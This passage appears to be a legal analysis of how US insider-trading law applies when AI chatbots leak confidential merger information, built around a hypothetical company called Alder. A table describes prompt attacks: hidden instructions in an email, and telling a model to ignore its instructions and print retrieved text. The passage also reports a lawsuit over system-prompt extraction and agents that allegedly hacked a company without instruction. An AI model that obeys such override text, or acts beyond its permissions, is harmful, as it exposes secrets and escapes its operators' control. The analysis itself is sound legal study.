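Suppose an Alder employee connects the website chatbot to a shared folder without noticing that the folder contains the merger memo. The employee has a duty to keep the memo secret but gains nothing from the leak and has been at most negligent, so there is no tipper under *Dirks* and *Obus*.

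The dissent in *Dirks* would probably lead to the same result. Justice Blackmun thought personal benefit should not matter, because shareholders lose the same amount whether or not the insider gains. But he wrote that the scienter requirement protects insiders who make good-faith errors. He saw no violation where an insider shares information with an adviser and does not intend anyone to trade on it.

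The trader would inherit no duty either, because a tippee's duty depends on a breach by the tipper, and there was none. A trader who hacked or deceived the system to get the answer could be liable on a separate basis. Juries do not always follow the logic of *Dirks*. According to Carlton Fields' *Tippee Liability If the Tipper Is Not Guilty?*, an Illinois jury in *United States v. Klundt* convicted a tippee while acquitting the alleged tipper. The tippee's request for an acquittal or a new trial was still pending in 2023.

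### A launch despite failed tests

Now suppose that Alder's security team asks the chatbot 1,000 questions before launch, and 30 answers reveal confidential figures. The head of the product sees the team's report and launches anyway. At that 3% rate, 10,000 questions over the nine days before the announcement would produce about 300 such answers.

The SEC would have a much better case on scienter, because an executive who ignores such a report may well be reckless about whether the chatbot discloses information. The SEC would still have to show that she was reckless about what it might disclose. This would be easy if the report mentioned the merger memo, but harder if it listed only outdated price lists.

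Proving personal benefit remains the main obstacle to holding the executive liable as a tipper. She may have earned a bonus for launching on time, and repairs might have delayed the launch by three months. The SEC could argue that she benefited indirectly by tolerating the leaks. Her lawyers would answer that the bonus rewarded the launch and that she would have received it even if the chatbot had leaked nothing. The defence has the stronger argument, because *Dirks* requires a benefit from the disclosure itself, and here the disclosure was an unwanted side effect. Recklessness about the harm to investors is therefore not enough to make a deployer a tipper.

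### Access sold because it reveals secrets

In the third version, an Alder executive discovers that the chatbot reveals deals and quietly sells traders access to it for that reason. This is close to an ordinary tipping case. The executive knows the information is secret, breaches a duty by disclosing it and receives money for doing so. The traders know what they are paying for, so they should know about the breach. It would not matter that software wrote each answer, or that the executive did not know which secret a particular trader would receive.

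The case is more complicated if Alder's whole board approves the sales and the money goes to the company, because then nobody has deceived Alder. Prosecutors could still argue that the directors broke their duty to shareholders and benefited indirectly through pay tied to revenue, or that Alder deceived the buyer. Both arguments are plausible, but they take more steps than a case against one executive who kept the money.

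### Is subscription revenue a personal benefit?

Many companies charge for their chatbots, so a deployer may be paid by the person who receives the secret. Suppose 2,000 customers each pay Alder $50 a month for a chatbot that answers technical questions about its products. One of them learns of the merger from the chatbot and trades. The $50 Alder received from this tippee was probably payment for technical answers rather than for the tip.

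A sensible way to decide whether Alder benefited from the leak would be to compare its revenue with what it would have earned without the leak. If removing the memo would leave monthly revenue at $100,000, Alder has gained nothing from the leak. If 40 trading firms each pay $5,000 a month for a service that would otherwise cost $50, together they pay $198,000 a month more than the ordinary price. Most of that extra money is probably payment for the secrets. *Dirks* quotes a law professor's explanation that such a disclosure is wrong because the insider is in effect selling the information.

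Hard cases would fall between these two. Word might spread among traders that Alder's chatbot leaks inside information, and subscriptions from investment funds might rise from 20 to 200. At $50 each, the extra revenue is only $9,000 a month, but it comes from the leaks. If Alder's managers don't know why the funds joined, they have a benefit without scienter. If they find out and leave the memo in place, they may have both. No court appears to have decided whether such income counts as a personal benefit, and *Dirks* treats personal benefit as a question of fact, so in many cases a jury would decide.

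The word "personally" also poses a difficulty, because the revenue belongs to Alder and the engineer who connected the folder receives the same salary either way. On this point, a case against the company would be easier than a case against her, if a court accepts that a company can be a tipper.

### Whose knowledge counts as Alder's

Alder can have scienter only through people. Michael and colleagues write that a firm does not automatically know everything its employees know. A court may still treat the firm as knowing what employees knew if they acted within their responsibilities, especially if they approved data sources, built the model or monitored it. Michael and colleagues suggest that the SEC would ask how the firm reviewed its data, whether anyone knew the data included MNPI, and who checked the outputs. They also see a risk in deliberately avoiding such knowledge.

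This approach is useful because it requires no new law and relies on evidence that companies already produce, such as approval forms, access settings and test reports. It would work well against an executive who ignored a failed test. However, Michael and colleagues wrote mainly about financial firms whose models inform trades, and they expressly left the personal-benefit requirement aside. Their approach can help prove what Alder knew, but it can't establish the personal benefit that a tipping case requires.

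Knowledge may also be divided among employees. The engineer who saw the failed tests may not know that Alder is for sale, and the finance chief who negotiated the sale may never have seen the tests. In that case, neither was reckless about leaking the merger, and courts have been reluctant to combine what two innocent employees knew to find that the company had a guilty state of mind.

Some courts will infer that a company acted knowingly even if no responsible individual is named. In *Makor Issues & Rights v. Tellabs* (2008), a federal appeals court gave the example of a carmaker that announces it has sold a million vehicles when it has sold none. Somebody senior must have approved the announcement and known it was false. The inference is harder to draw from a chatbot's answers, because nobody at Alder approves each one before a visitor reads it. It would be easier to draw if the board had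 approved connecting the chatbot to the deal team's files.

A Canadian decision shows how readily a tribunal may hold a company responsible for its chatbot's words. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission". It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

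*Moffatt* supports only one step of a case against Alder, the claim that Alder could not disown its chatbot's answer. The tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care, which is negligence, not scienter. Moffatt also won because the chatbot's answer was false, whereas the answer about $42 is true. In any case, a decision by a Canadian small-claims tribunal does not bind a US court.

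### The criminal statute and the personal-benefit test

Prosecutors can charge insider trading as a crime under the Securities Exchange Act, the law behind Rule 10b-5. In *O'Hagan*, the U.S. Supreme Court stressed that they must prove a wilful violation, and that a defendant who proves ignorance of the rule cannot go to prison for breaking it. Prosecutors can also use a separate statute, 18 U.S.C. 1348, which Congress passed in 2002. It covers anyone who knowingly carries out, or attempts, a scheme to defraud in connection with a public company's securities. The maximum sentence is 25 years.

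Neither section 1348 nor Rule 10b-5 mentions personal benefit. *United States v. Blaszczak* raised the question of whether courts should read the *Dirks* test into both. David Blaszczak, a consultant, obtained unpublished plans for Medicare payments from an employee of the agency that runs the programme, and passed them to people at a hedge fund. The jury acquitted the defendants of the charges that required a personal benefit and convicted them of others that did not, including some under section 1348.

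In 2019 the federal appeals court in New York upheld those convictions and ruled that the *Dirks* test did not apply to section 1348. The Supreme Court set that judgment aside in January 2021 and told the appeals court to reconsider it in light of a new decision on what counts as property. In December 2022 the appeals court threw out the fraud convictions because the agency's regulatory plans were not its property. The 2019 ruling is no longer binding, and *Blaszczak* leaves open whether section 1348 requires a personal benefit, although two of the three judges wrote separately in 2022 to question the earlier ruling.

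The 2022 decision would not help someone who leaked Alder's secret, because under *O'Hagan* a company's confidential business information is its property. But section 1348 requires a knowing scheme to defraud, so it would not cover the careless employee. It probably would not cover the executive who ignored the failed tests either, unless prosecutors could show that she meant to cheat someone.

Section 1348 might matter most when someone leaks deliberately but has no obvious gain. Suppose an angry engineer adds the merger memo to the public chatbot so that strangers can profit at Alder's expense. She has received no money and made no gift to a friend, though a prosecutor might argue that she intended to benefit the traders and so meets the personal benefit test in *Dirks*. Under the 2019 reading of section 1348, the prosecutor would not need that argument, but would still have to prove that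 she fraudulently took Alder's property, and Congress may not have meant that to cover leaking a memo through a chatbot for revenge.

### How much the law should change

If Michael and colleagues are right, existing law can be applied to most AI cases by looking at the people involved. Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, is less confident. In *Agentic AI and securities law*, Hall argues that securities law depends on "pinpointing who decided what, and why". AI agents can plan and act for long periods, often without a person directing each step.

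Hall's best evidence is an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face without human instruction. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, he asks whether anything could replace scienter if nobody is behind a financial crime. An agent that found Alder's memo by itself and sent it to an investor to complete some unrelated task would be a clear example of this problem, because there might be no reckless human decision close to the disclosure.

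The Alder chatbot is an easier case. People chose the folder, set the permissions and decided when to launch, so investigators can ask what each of them knew. The main difficulty is that careless decisions do not break this law. Congress could address that without a theory of machine intent, for example by making companies liable for negligence.

Manabat thinks existing duties cover only part of the risk. He notes that no statute or SEC rule dealt specifically with AI and insider trading when he wrote in 2026. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew proposed rules on conflicts of interest in firms' use of predictive technology, and has said it will focus on traditional insider trading cases. The threat of prison or a fine also does not deter software the way it may deter an employee. Manabat concludes that financial firms should write their own AI policies without waiting for regulators.

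He suggests that an AI agent's disclosure to an outsider might create liability under a tipper and tippee theory. For an accidental leak, that theory still requires a person who benefited, but a written policy could make it easier to prove a duty. In *SEC v. Panuwat*, a court relied partly on a company's insider trading policy to find that an employee might have had a duty not to trade another company's shares. If Alder's policy bans staff from connecting deal files to a chatbot, it would protect Alder's secret but increase the legal risk for an engineer who connects them anyway, because she can hardly say she did not know the files were confidential.

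Davis (2025), in *The Misconceived Personal-Benefit Requirement of Insider Trading Law*, objects to the benefit test itself. Courts treat the tipper's benefit as a substitute for the profit the tipper could have made by trading. Davis argues that the wrong is the unauthorized trade, since an insider who trades on a secret and loses money has still made one. On this view, courts should treat the tippee's trade as a substitute for the one the tipper might have made, whether or not the tipper benefited.

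Blackmun's dissent also compares company insiders to trustees, whom the law holds responsible for losses caused by a breach of trust even if they gained nothing. He saw no reason to treat insiders more gently. The majority answered that analysts question company officials every day, and that without a limiting principle neither side could tell which conversations were legal. *Explaining Dirks* (Vollmer, 2021) argues that courts have already stretched tipping liability too far, and that the Court meant to allow tipping claims only in narrow circumstances where the insider's wrongdoing was not in doubt.

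Davis has the stronger argument about what harms investors, since the person who sells Alder shares at $30 loses the same $12 whether or not anyone paid for the tip. But dropping the benefit test would not make every leak illegal. If nobody meant the secret to reach a trader, the stranger's purchase is hard to treat as a substitute for one an Alder insider might have made. The SEC would also still have to prove scienter. The change would matter most to the executive who read the failed tests and launched the model anyway, because the lack of a personal benefit is her best defence.

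## The outside user who trades on a model's answer

The person who bought the shares might be liable even if nobody at Alder is liable for a leak. In November 2025 the investor Nic Carter posted a scenario on X about such a buyer. As Blockchain.News' *AI Chat Suggests M&A Target Stock* (2025) describes it, someone uploads confidential merger papers to a chatbot such as ChatGPT for legal review. Another user later asks which shares to buy, and the chatbot recommends the takeover target. Carter asked whether this would be insider trading.

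A provider would hardly have time to train a model on Alder's papers before the announcement, but a retrieval system could produce the same recommendation. Suppose three people each buy 1,000 Alder shares at $30 after using a chatbot:

- Ann asks for five undervalued industrial companies. Alder is on the list, and nothing in the answer hints at a deal.
- Ben asks whether Alder will stay independent. The answer quotes a memo headed "strictly confidential", in which the board accepts $42 a share.
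- Cara tells Alder's chatbot that she is one of the company's outside lawyers and asks for the agreed price.

Under current US law, Ann is almost certainly safe and Cara is at serious risk. Ben is probably safe if the leak was an accident and he has no other connection to Alder.

### Ann: a recommendation with no explanation

The SEC's Rule 10b5-1 treats a trade as "on the basis of" MNPI if the trader was aware of the information when trading. Ann knows only that a chatbot recommended Alder. That recommendation is probably not material by itself, because chatbots recommend shares all the time and a reasonable investor would give one more opinion little weight. It would matter much more to someone who knew that merger papers had influenced it. Ann doesn't know this, so she also lacks scienter.

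The law firm Gesmer raises the harder question of whether a financial firm is trading on MNPI when its traders rely on a model trained on MNPI, even if no one at the firm reviewed the data. A firm that trained the model itself may have staff who knew what was in the files, whereas Ann had no part in the training and cannot inspect the model.

She also has no duty to Alder's shareholders. *Duty Bound* (Sack and Ronald, 2024) traces the requirement of such a duty to *Chiarella v. United States* (1980). Vincent Chiarella handled takeover bidders' documents at a financial printer. The documents hid the targets' names, but he worked them out from other details and bought the targets' shares. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because he was not an insider of the targets and had no duty to tell their shareholders what he knew.

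Ann would therefore have no duty even if she inferred the deal from a pattern in the chatbot's answers. Chiarella would be easier to prosecute today, because *O'Hagan* lets prosecutors charge someone with deceiving an employer or its clients. But Ann has no such relationship with the source of the information.

### Ben: an answer that is plainly confidential

Ben knows the price and that the board has accepted it. These facts are material, and he knows from the memo's heading that they are secret. He is therefore aware of MNPI, but Rule 10b5-1 does not create a duty not to trade. If the leak was an accident, he inherits no duty from Alder's staff, much like the football coach in *Switzer*.

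The result would change if the buyer planned a tender offer, because Rule 14e-3 does not require a breach of duty. It would also change if Ben worked for a supplier that had promised Alder confidentiality.

The SEC might look for such a promise in the chatbot's terms of use. Under its Rule 10b5-2, a person who agrees to keep information confidential takes on a duty of trust or confidence. If Ben clicked "I accept" on terms requiring him to keep confidential anything the chatbot reveals about Alder, the SEC could argue that he agreed to do so. But a court might well hesitate to find a relationship of trust between a website and an anonymous visitor who never read the terms.

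### Use or knowing possession

Now suppose that Ben does have a duty, because he works for that supplier, and says he was going to buy the shares anyway. Axelrod and Engelmyer, in *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era*, explain that courts disagree about whether this is a defence. The disagreement goes back to three federal appeals court decisions:

- In *United States v. Teicher* (1993), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that knowing possession is enough. The government need not prove that the secret caused the trade.
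- In *SEC v. Adler* (1998), the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, required proof that the insider used the secret. Trading while in possession of it creates a strong inference of use, but the insider can rebut that inference with evidence.
- In *United States v. Smith* (1998), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, also required use. It rejected the *Adler* inference in criminal cases, where prosecutors cannot rely on such presumptions.

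If Ben had bought 1,000 Alder shares on the first of every month for a year, and did so again the day after he saw the memo, his records would be good evidence for him under *Adler* but would not help him under *Teicher*. If he had bought 20,000 shares that day instead, the change in his habits would support the government under either test.

In 2000 the SEC tried to settle whether liability requires a trader to use inside information or only to knowingly possess it. Its Rule 10b5-1 adopted an awareness test, which is close to knowing possession. However, appeals courts still required proof of use in decisions from 2008 and 2016, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, which Axelrod and Engelmyer think may lead more courts to prefer the use test.

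### An AI analysis as a defence

Axelrod and Engelmyer argue that AI could give someone like Ben a ready-made defence. After reading the memo, he could ask another chatbot to analyse Alder's published accounts, obtain a detailed case for buying and say he relied on it. They acknowledge that a trader could have done something similar with Google searches ten years ago. But AI makes it much easier to build a coherent argument for a trade, and they think this may be enough to create reasonable doubt.

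The defence is weak under the knowing-possession test, because Ben still knew about the deal when he bought. Under the use test, it depends on whether a jury believes the analysis was his real reason. Chat records could easily hurt him. If he read the memo at 10:02 and asked for "reasons to buy Alder" at 10:10, he would seem to have made up his mind already. An analysis of long-term value would also be a poor explanation for buying options that expire in two weeks. He would be more convincing if he had requested the analysis before he saw the memo, or had run the same analysis on 30 companies and bought several of them.

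In Carter's scenario, the chatbot's analysis is not an independent reason to trade if merger papers influenced it. Ben could not rely on the analysis if he knew where it came from.

### Fragments and the mosaic theory

Analysts often combine public facts with small pieces of non-public information to value a company. Under the mosaic theory, this is lawful if no single non-public piece is material. Michael and colleagues add that the pieces must not carry any restriction on their use that would make the trading improper. The mosaic defence has a mixed record in court. Axelrod and Engelmyer note that it failed for several prominent defendants, including the hedge fund manager Raj Rajaratnam.

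Suppose the chatbot never shows Ben the memo, but draws on Alder's other files and mentions the retention plan, the directors' dealing ban and the takeover lawyers' invoices in separate answers. If none of these facts is material and Ben works out the deal himself, he has a reasonable argument under the mosaic theory.

The argument is harder if the model combines the facts and writes "Alder appears to be for sale". A court could treat that sentence as an analyst's opinion or as a material fact in its own right. If the model relied only on the three minor facts, its answer resembles an analyst's work. If the merger memo was also in its context window, the answer may pass on the memo's contents. Ben could tell the difference only if he knew which sources the software retrieved, and many chatbots don't show them.

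### Cara: lying to the model

Cara had no duty to Alder, but she lied to get the price. The leading case on this kind of deception is the Second Circuit's *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009). In October 2007 Oleksandr Dorozhko, a Ukrainian, bought options that would pay off if shares in the healthcare data company IMS Health fell. The SEC alleged that he had hacked into a server and seen the company's disappointing results before their release. He made about $286,000 overnight. According to the SEC, the trial court ruled that "hacking and trading" was not a violation because he had broken no duty connected with the trade.

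The appeals court reversed that decision. Keeping quiet is deceptive only if a person has a duty to speak, but a false statement can be deceptive without that duty. The court said that lying about one's identity to reach restricted information, and then stealing it, is plainly deceptive. It was unsure whether merely exploiting a weakness in computer code is deception or just theft. It sent the case back to the trial court to consider how the hacker got in, and the SEC won in 2010.

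A misleading prompt could fall on either side of that line. No court appears to have applied *Dorozhko* to a chatbot, so the last column of this table is a prediction.

| What the user does | False statement | Likely treatment under *Dorozhko* |
|---|---|---|
| Logs in with a stolen password | Yes, about identity | Deception |
| Claims to be Alder's lawyer | Yes, about identity | Deception, if the claim got the answer |
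| Sends an employee an ordinary-looking email with hidden instructions for the assistant | Arguably, about the email's purpose | Unclear |
| Tells the model to ignore its instructions and print the retrieved text | No | Probably exploitation of a weakness |
| Asks an ordinary question | No | Neither |

Cara's lawyers could argue that her lie made no difference. Investigators could test this by asking the chatbot the same question 50 times with the false claim and 50 times without it. If it gives the price 40 times with the claim and twice without, the lie clearly mattered. If it gives the price about 40 times either way, Cara looks more like Ben. Her lawyers might instead argue that software cannot be deceived, but that is a weaker defence. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2009) reads *Dorozhko* as covering a hacker who lies about her identity to gain access, and a login page is software too.

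The ruling also may not apply everywhere, because it appears to conflict with a 2007 decision of the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra. However, Arnold & Porter point out that the government more commonly charges hackers under the computer fraud statute, which does not depend on anyone trading shares.

### Prompt attacks as trade-secret theft

*OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical* might have shown how a US court would treat a misleading prompt. OpenEvidence runs an AI tool for medical professionals. In February 2025 it accused Pathway, a Canadian competitor, of using "dozens" of prompt injection attacks to extract proprietary information. According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), Pathway allegedly impersonated a medical provider in Florida to get past limits on who could use the tool.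 Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) says the target was the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model.

The alleged conduct involved both a false identity and commands that exploited the model, so a ruling could have been useful on both. Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case, but OpenEvidence dropped it in October 2025, after the telehealth company Doximity bought Pathway. The dismissal was without prejudice, so OpenEvidence can bring the claims again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence planned to pursue them in a separate suit against Doximity. In September 2025, Doximity had asked a judge to dismiss that suit, and no ruling on the request appears to be public.

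Trade-secret law could suit Alder better than *Dorozhko* in one respect. The federal statute lists both theft and misrepresentation as improper ways to obtain a secret, so Alder might not have to prove which one Cara used. But Alder would have to show that it took reasonable steps to keep the merger price secret, which would be difficult if it had connected a public chatbot to the deal folder.

### Using someone else's access

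A user might also reach the memo through someone who trusts them. Suppose Cara's partner works on the Alder deal and lets her borrow a work laptop. She asks Copilot about the merger, and it answers using her partner's permissions. She has not lied to the software, and her partner has not tipped her.

The US government is pursuing a similar theory against Justin Jennings, a former professional footballer. On June 23, 2026, the SEC and federal prosecutors in New Jersey charged him over trades in eight companies. According to O'Melveny's *Insider Trading by Personal Betrayal* (2026), he allegedly made more than $2.7 million using information from his romantic partner's work laptop. She worked for an investor relations firm and had given him the password. She had also shown him how the firm's internal database worked, because she thought he was interested in coding. The government does not allege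 that she knew about the trades.

The government's case depends on a duty that Jennings allegedly owed her because of their relationship. Rule 10b5-2 recognizes such a duty where two people have a history of sharing confidences, but O'Melveny notes that the government has not alleged a pattern of sharing *business* confidences. The only appeals court to uphold that part of the rule explicitly relied on deference to the SEC, which courts no longer have to give. The charges had not been tested in court by mid-July 2026, and no later ruling appears to be public. If the theory succeeds, it would cover Cara's use of the laptop but not Ben's conversation with a public chatbot.

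### Buying shares in a related company

News of the Alder deal might also raise the share price of Rowan, an invented competitor that investors think could be the next target. A trader might try to avoid the rules on Alder's shares by buying Rowan's instead, a practice lawyers call shadow trading.

In *SEC v. Panuwat*, Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned that a larger firm was ready to buy it. Seven minutes after an email from the chief executive about the deal, Panuwat bought options on Incyte, another drug company, according to the law firm Proskauer. In April 2024 a jury found him liable. The judge ordered him to pay $321,197.40, which the law firm Freshfields says was three times his profit, which would make his profit about $107,000.

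Panuwat appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard arguments on June 11, 2026. His employer's policy barred staff from using its secrets to trade in "another publicly traded company", and the two sides disagree about whether that included Incyte. One judge called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch", and another was sceptical of several defence arguments. Akin's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) suggests that Panuwat might win a new trial at most. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. If it upholds the verdict, it will be the first federal appeals court to accept the theory, according to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider "Shadow" Theory of Insider Trading*.

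The case matters most for an Alder employee who finds the memo through Copilot and buys Rowan shares. Sack and Ronald criticize the fact that the legality of such a trade can depend on how a company words its own policy. Ben is an outsider, so he has no employer's policy to break. Buying Rowan shares instead would do little to protect Cara, because her possible liability comes from her lie, and the law covers deception connected with the purchase of any security. The SEC would still have to prove that the Alder deal was material to Rowan's shares.

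### Investors who did not want to know

An answer can also harm someone who already had good reasons to trade. In *Insider Tainting*, Verstein (2018) describes how people can use an unwanted tip to stop an investor from trading. His main example is Mark Cuban, who owned 6.3% of the internet company Mamma.com. Its chief executive told him about a confidential plan to issue new shares, which would dilute existing holdings. According to the SEC's complaint, Cuban replied, "Well, now I'm screwed. I can't sell."

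Cuban sold anyway and may have avoided a loss of $750,000. He said he had already planned to sell and had never promised to keep the information confidential. He eventually won, but Verstein writes that it took him nine years to establish his version of events. The company's managers had reasons to want him to keep his shares, which may or may not be why the chief executive gave him the information.

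A chatbot could put an investor in this position by accident. A pension fund manager who has spent a month preparing to buy Alder might ask about its factories and receive the merger price in the answer. Someone could also pass on the secret deliberately, for example by emailing it to the fund so that the fund's AI assistant includes it in the manager's morning summary. Verstein points out that the rules on tender offers can bar people from trading even if they tried to avoid the information.

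If the deal is an ordinary merger and the manager has no duty to Alder, the law probably allows the purchase. Records of the earlier research would help the manager under the use test. Rule 10b5-1 also protects some trades made under a plan adopted before the trader learned the secret, but a manager who was still preparing to buy may not have such a plan. A cautious manager might wait for the announcement and pay about $42 for shares that the fund had been ready to buy at $30.

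## Duties that apply without a tipper's gain: SEC v. Virtu, Regulation FD and EU law

Ben may be able to keep his profit if the leak was an accident and nobody at Alder gained from it, but regulators could still act against a company that handled the secret. Some rules require financial firms to guard inside information, and others require listed companies to publish information they have leaked. A regulator can enforce these rules without proving that anyone traded or received a personal benefit.

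### The shared passwords at Virtu

Virtu Americas, a US broker-dealer, executes orders for large institutions and also trades with its own money. In September 2023 the SEC sued the firm and its parent company, Virtu Financial. According to *Virtu Financial Inc. and Virtu Americas LLC* (2023), the SEC's summary of its complaint, practically anyone at the firm and its affiliates, including the firm's own traders, could open a database of customers' completed orders with one of two generic usernames and passwords that staff widely knew and shared. The SEC alleged that this went on from about January 2018 to early April 2019.

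The records included the customer's name, the security, whether the customer was buying or selling, the price and the volume. Suppose a pension fund wants 500,000 shares and buys the first 100,000 on Monday. A trader who sees Monday's orders might guess that more are coming, buy shares before the fund does and profit when the fund's later orders push up the price. The SEC described a similar risk but did not allege that anyone had traded this way.

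Sidley's *US SEC Files Litigated Charges Against Broker-Dealer and Parent for Misleading Disclosures* (2023) contrasts the Virtu case with a 2011 case in which the SEC alleged that a firm's traders had used customers' order information. In Virtu, the SEC objected to employees merely having access to such information. It also alleged that Virtu Americas did not know which employees were using the database and so could not test for misuse.

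Virtu Financial (2023) rejected the allegations and called the wider access "hypothetical". It said it had found the problem itself, disclosed it during a routine SEC examination in 2019 and later supplied more than 30,000 documents, none of which indicated misuse. Reporting the problem counts in Virtu's favour, but the lack of evidence of misuse is less reassuring because shared passwords make it hard to tell who opened which record.

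In August 2024 the judge refused to dismiss the case. Lawyers for both sides agreed at the hearing that no earlier decision on the main rule was on point, according to National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025). The case settled on December 2, 2025. The SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025) reports that Virtu Americas agreed to a $2.5 million penalty and a permanent order not to violate the main rule, without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC dropped its other claims, including all those against the parent company.

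### A shared AI index at a bank

The Virtu case involved section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, which covers broker-dealers. Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act (U.S. Code *§ 80b–4a*) places a similar duty on investment advisers, including many fund managers. An adviser must "establish, maintain, and enforce" written policies and procedures reasonably designed to prevent misuse of MNPI, so having a good policy without enforcing it is not enough. What is reasonable depends partly on the nature of the adviser's business.

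Suppose the bank advising Alder builds an AI assistant that searches one index of all the bank's files. The assistant retrieves documents through an account that can read everything, and it does not check which employee is asking. A trader at the bank asks which industrial companies might attract a buyer, and the assistant retrieves the Alder memo and adds it to the prompt.

That account works much like Virtu's shared passwords. If the logs record only the account's name, the bank also has Virtu's second problem, because it can't tell which traders saw the memo. If 200 traders each ask ten questions a day and one question in 1,000 retrieves a passage about a live deal, the assistant will expose about two such passages a day. The bank would struggle to argue that misuse was unforeseeable.

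Michael and colleagues write that the SEC may examine a firm's controls if an AI tool has access to MNPI and misuse was foreseeable. The bank could therefore be in violation as soon as it switches on the assistant, before anyone asks a question. Alder's secret will be public in nine days, but the bank will have new deals by then, so its exposure continues as long as traders can access the index.

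Section 204A fits a leak to an outsider less well, because it concerns misuse by the adviser or people associated with it that violates the securities laws. Section 15(g) has similar wording for brokers. If the bank's public chatbot gives the price to Ben, and Ben may lawfully trade on it, the bank could argue that nobody associated with it misused anything. The SEC could reply that the same index exposed the memo to the bank's own staff. In its complaint against Virtu, the SEC also mentioned the risk that traders would share customer data outside the firm.

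The bank could also be liable for false promises to its clients. The SEC accused both Virtu companies of falsely telling customers that only employees who needed the data could see it. It argued that the companies had earned commissions from customers who might otherwise have gone elsewhere. It sued under a law against fraud in the offer or sale of securities, which requires proof only of negligence. These claims survived the motion to dismiss, but the SEC dropped them in the settlement.

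Gesmer Updegrove's *AI, MNPI, and the SEC* predicts that early AI cases will also concern gaps between what firms say about their controls and what they do. This is plausible because such gaps are fairly easy to prove. An investigator can compare a brochure that promises "only your deal team can see your files" with the index's access settings. Proving that one memo in a training set influenced a particular trade would be much harder.

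The current SEC generally prefers traditional fraud cases, but the National Law Review article takes the Virtu settlement as a sign that the agency will still pursue some failures of policy and procedure. Neither section covers ordinary companies. Alder sells industrial products and is not a broker or an investment adviser, so the SEC could not use either section against it over its own chatbot, or against an AI provider that does no brokerage or advisory business.

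### Who speaks for a listed company

Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") does apply to a US listed company like Alder. The SEC adopted it in 2000 after reports that companies were giving analysts and large investors early warnings about their results. Under the eCFR's *§ 243.100 General rule regarding selective disclosure*, a company that discloses MNPI about itself to certain people must also disclose it to the public, simultaneously if the selective disclosure was intentional and promptly if it was not.

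The rule covers disclosures by the company or by a person acting on its behalf. The eCFR's *§ 243.101 Definitions* limits such people to senior officials, including investor relations and public relations officers, and other employees or agents who regularly communicate with market professionals or shareholders. It excludes anyone who discloses the information in breach of a duty to the company. An Alder engineer who secretly gives the memo to her brother is therefore not acting on Alder's behalf under this rule.

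A chatbot on Alder's investor page regularly answers shareholders' questions, a job an investor relations officer would otherwise do. Alder could argue that software is neither an employee nor an agent, because the law normally treats only people and organizations as agents. But Regulation FD also covers disclosures by the company itself, and Alder put the chatbot there to give investors information. The SEC would have a good argument that the chatbot's answers are Alder's own, as the Canadian tribunal held for Air Canada's chatbot.

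The argument is weaker for a chatbot that helps customers choose spare parts. Before adopting the rule, the SEC narrowed it to exclude ordinary business communications with customers and suppliers. Neither the SEC nor a court appears to have applied Regulation FD to a chatbot of either kind.

### Which users matter

A disclosure triggers the rule only if it reaches someone in one of four groups. Three are made up of professionals and people connected to them: brokers and dealers; investment advisers and large institutional managers; and investment funds. The fourth is the company's shareholders, if it is reasonably foreseeable that they will trade on the information.

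Regulation FD does not require Alder to publish what the chatbot told Ben if he owns no Alder shares and does not work in finance, but it probably does if he already owns 100 shares. The rule therefore suits public chatbots poorly, because Alder may not know who is asking. But a chatbot that leaks repeatedly is likely to reach someone the rule covers. If 5% of visitors to the spare-parts chatbot are professionals or shareholders likely to trade, and it reveals the price to 30 visitors, the chance that at least one is covered is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. On the investor page, where half the visitors might be covered, the chance would be about 97% after five leaks.

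The rule exempts disclosures to people who owe the company a duty of confidence, such as its lawyers, and to anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information secret. Alder might argue that every visitor agreed to this by accepting the chatbot's terms of use. The SEC might use the same click against Ben under Rule 10b5-2, and a court could have the same doubts here about whether the click created a real agreement.

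### How fast Alder must publish

A disclosure is intentional if the person making it knows, or is reckless in not knowing, that the information is material and non-public. Nobody at Alder composes the chatbot's answers, so most leaks would probably be unintentional. But if the SEC could treat a disclosure as made by the executive who launched the chatbot despite failed tests, and could show that she was reckless, Alder would have had to publish the information at the moment it leaked.

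The SEC wrote in 2000 that a judgment might be reckless in a prepared statement but not in an impromptu answer to an unexpected question. A chatbot's answer resembles both, because nobody prepared its wording but Alder had time to check the files before connecting them to the chatbot.

After an unintentional disclosure, Alder must publish the information as soon as reasonably practicable, and at the latest within 24 hours or by the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later. This period starts when a senior official learns of the leak and knows, or is reckless in not knowing, that the information is material and non-public.

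Suppose the chatbot reveals the $42 price on Monday and Alder's head of investor relations reads the conversation at 3 p.m. on Wednesday. Alder then has until 3 p.m. on Thursday at the latest to make the price public. If she reads it after trading closes on Friday, the deadline is the start of trading on Monday.

If nobody reads the chatbot's logs, the deadline for public disclosure may never start to run, and the company may reach its planned merger announcement without violating this rule. A company that monitors its chatbot closely may have to announce the merger early. Alder still has a good reason to read the logs, because finding the leak quickly would let it remove the memo before more visitors see it.

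### Whether one answer is public disclosure

A chatbot's answer to one visitor would almost certainly not count as public disclosure under Regulation FD. The rule requires a company to either file a Form 8-K, the SEC's form for reporting major events, or use another method reasonably designed to reach the public broadly without excluding anyone.

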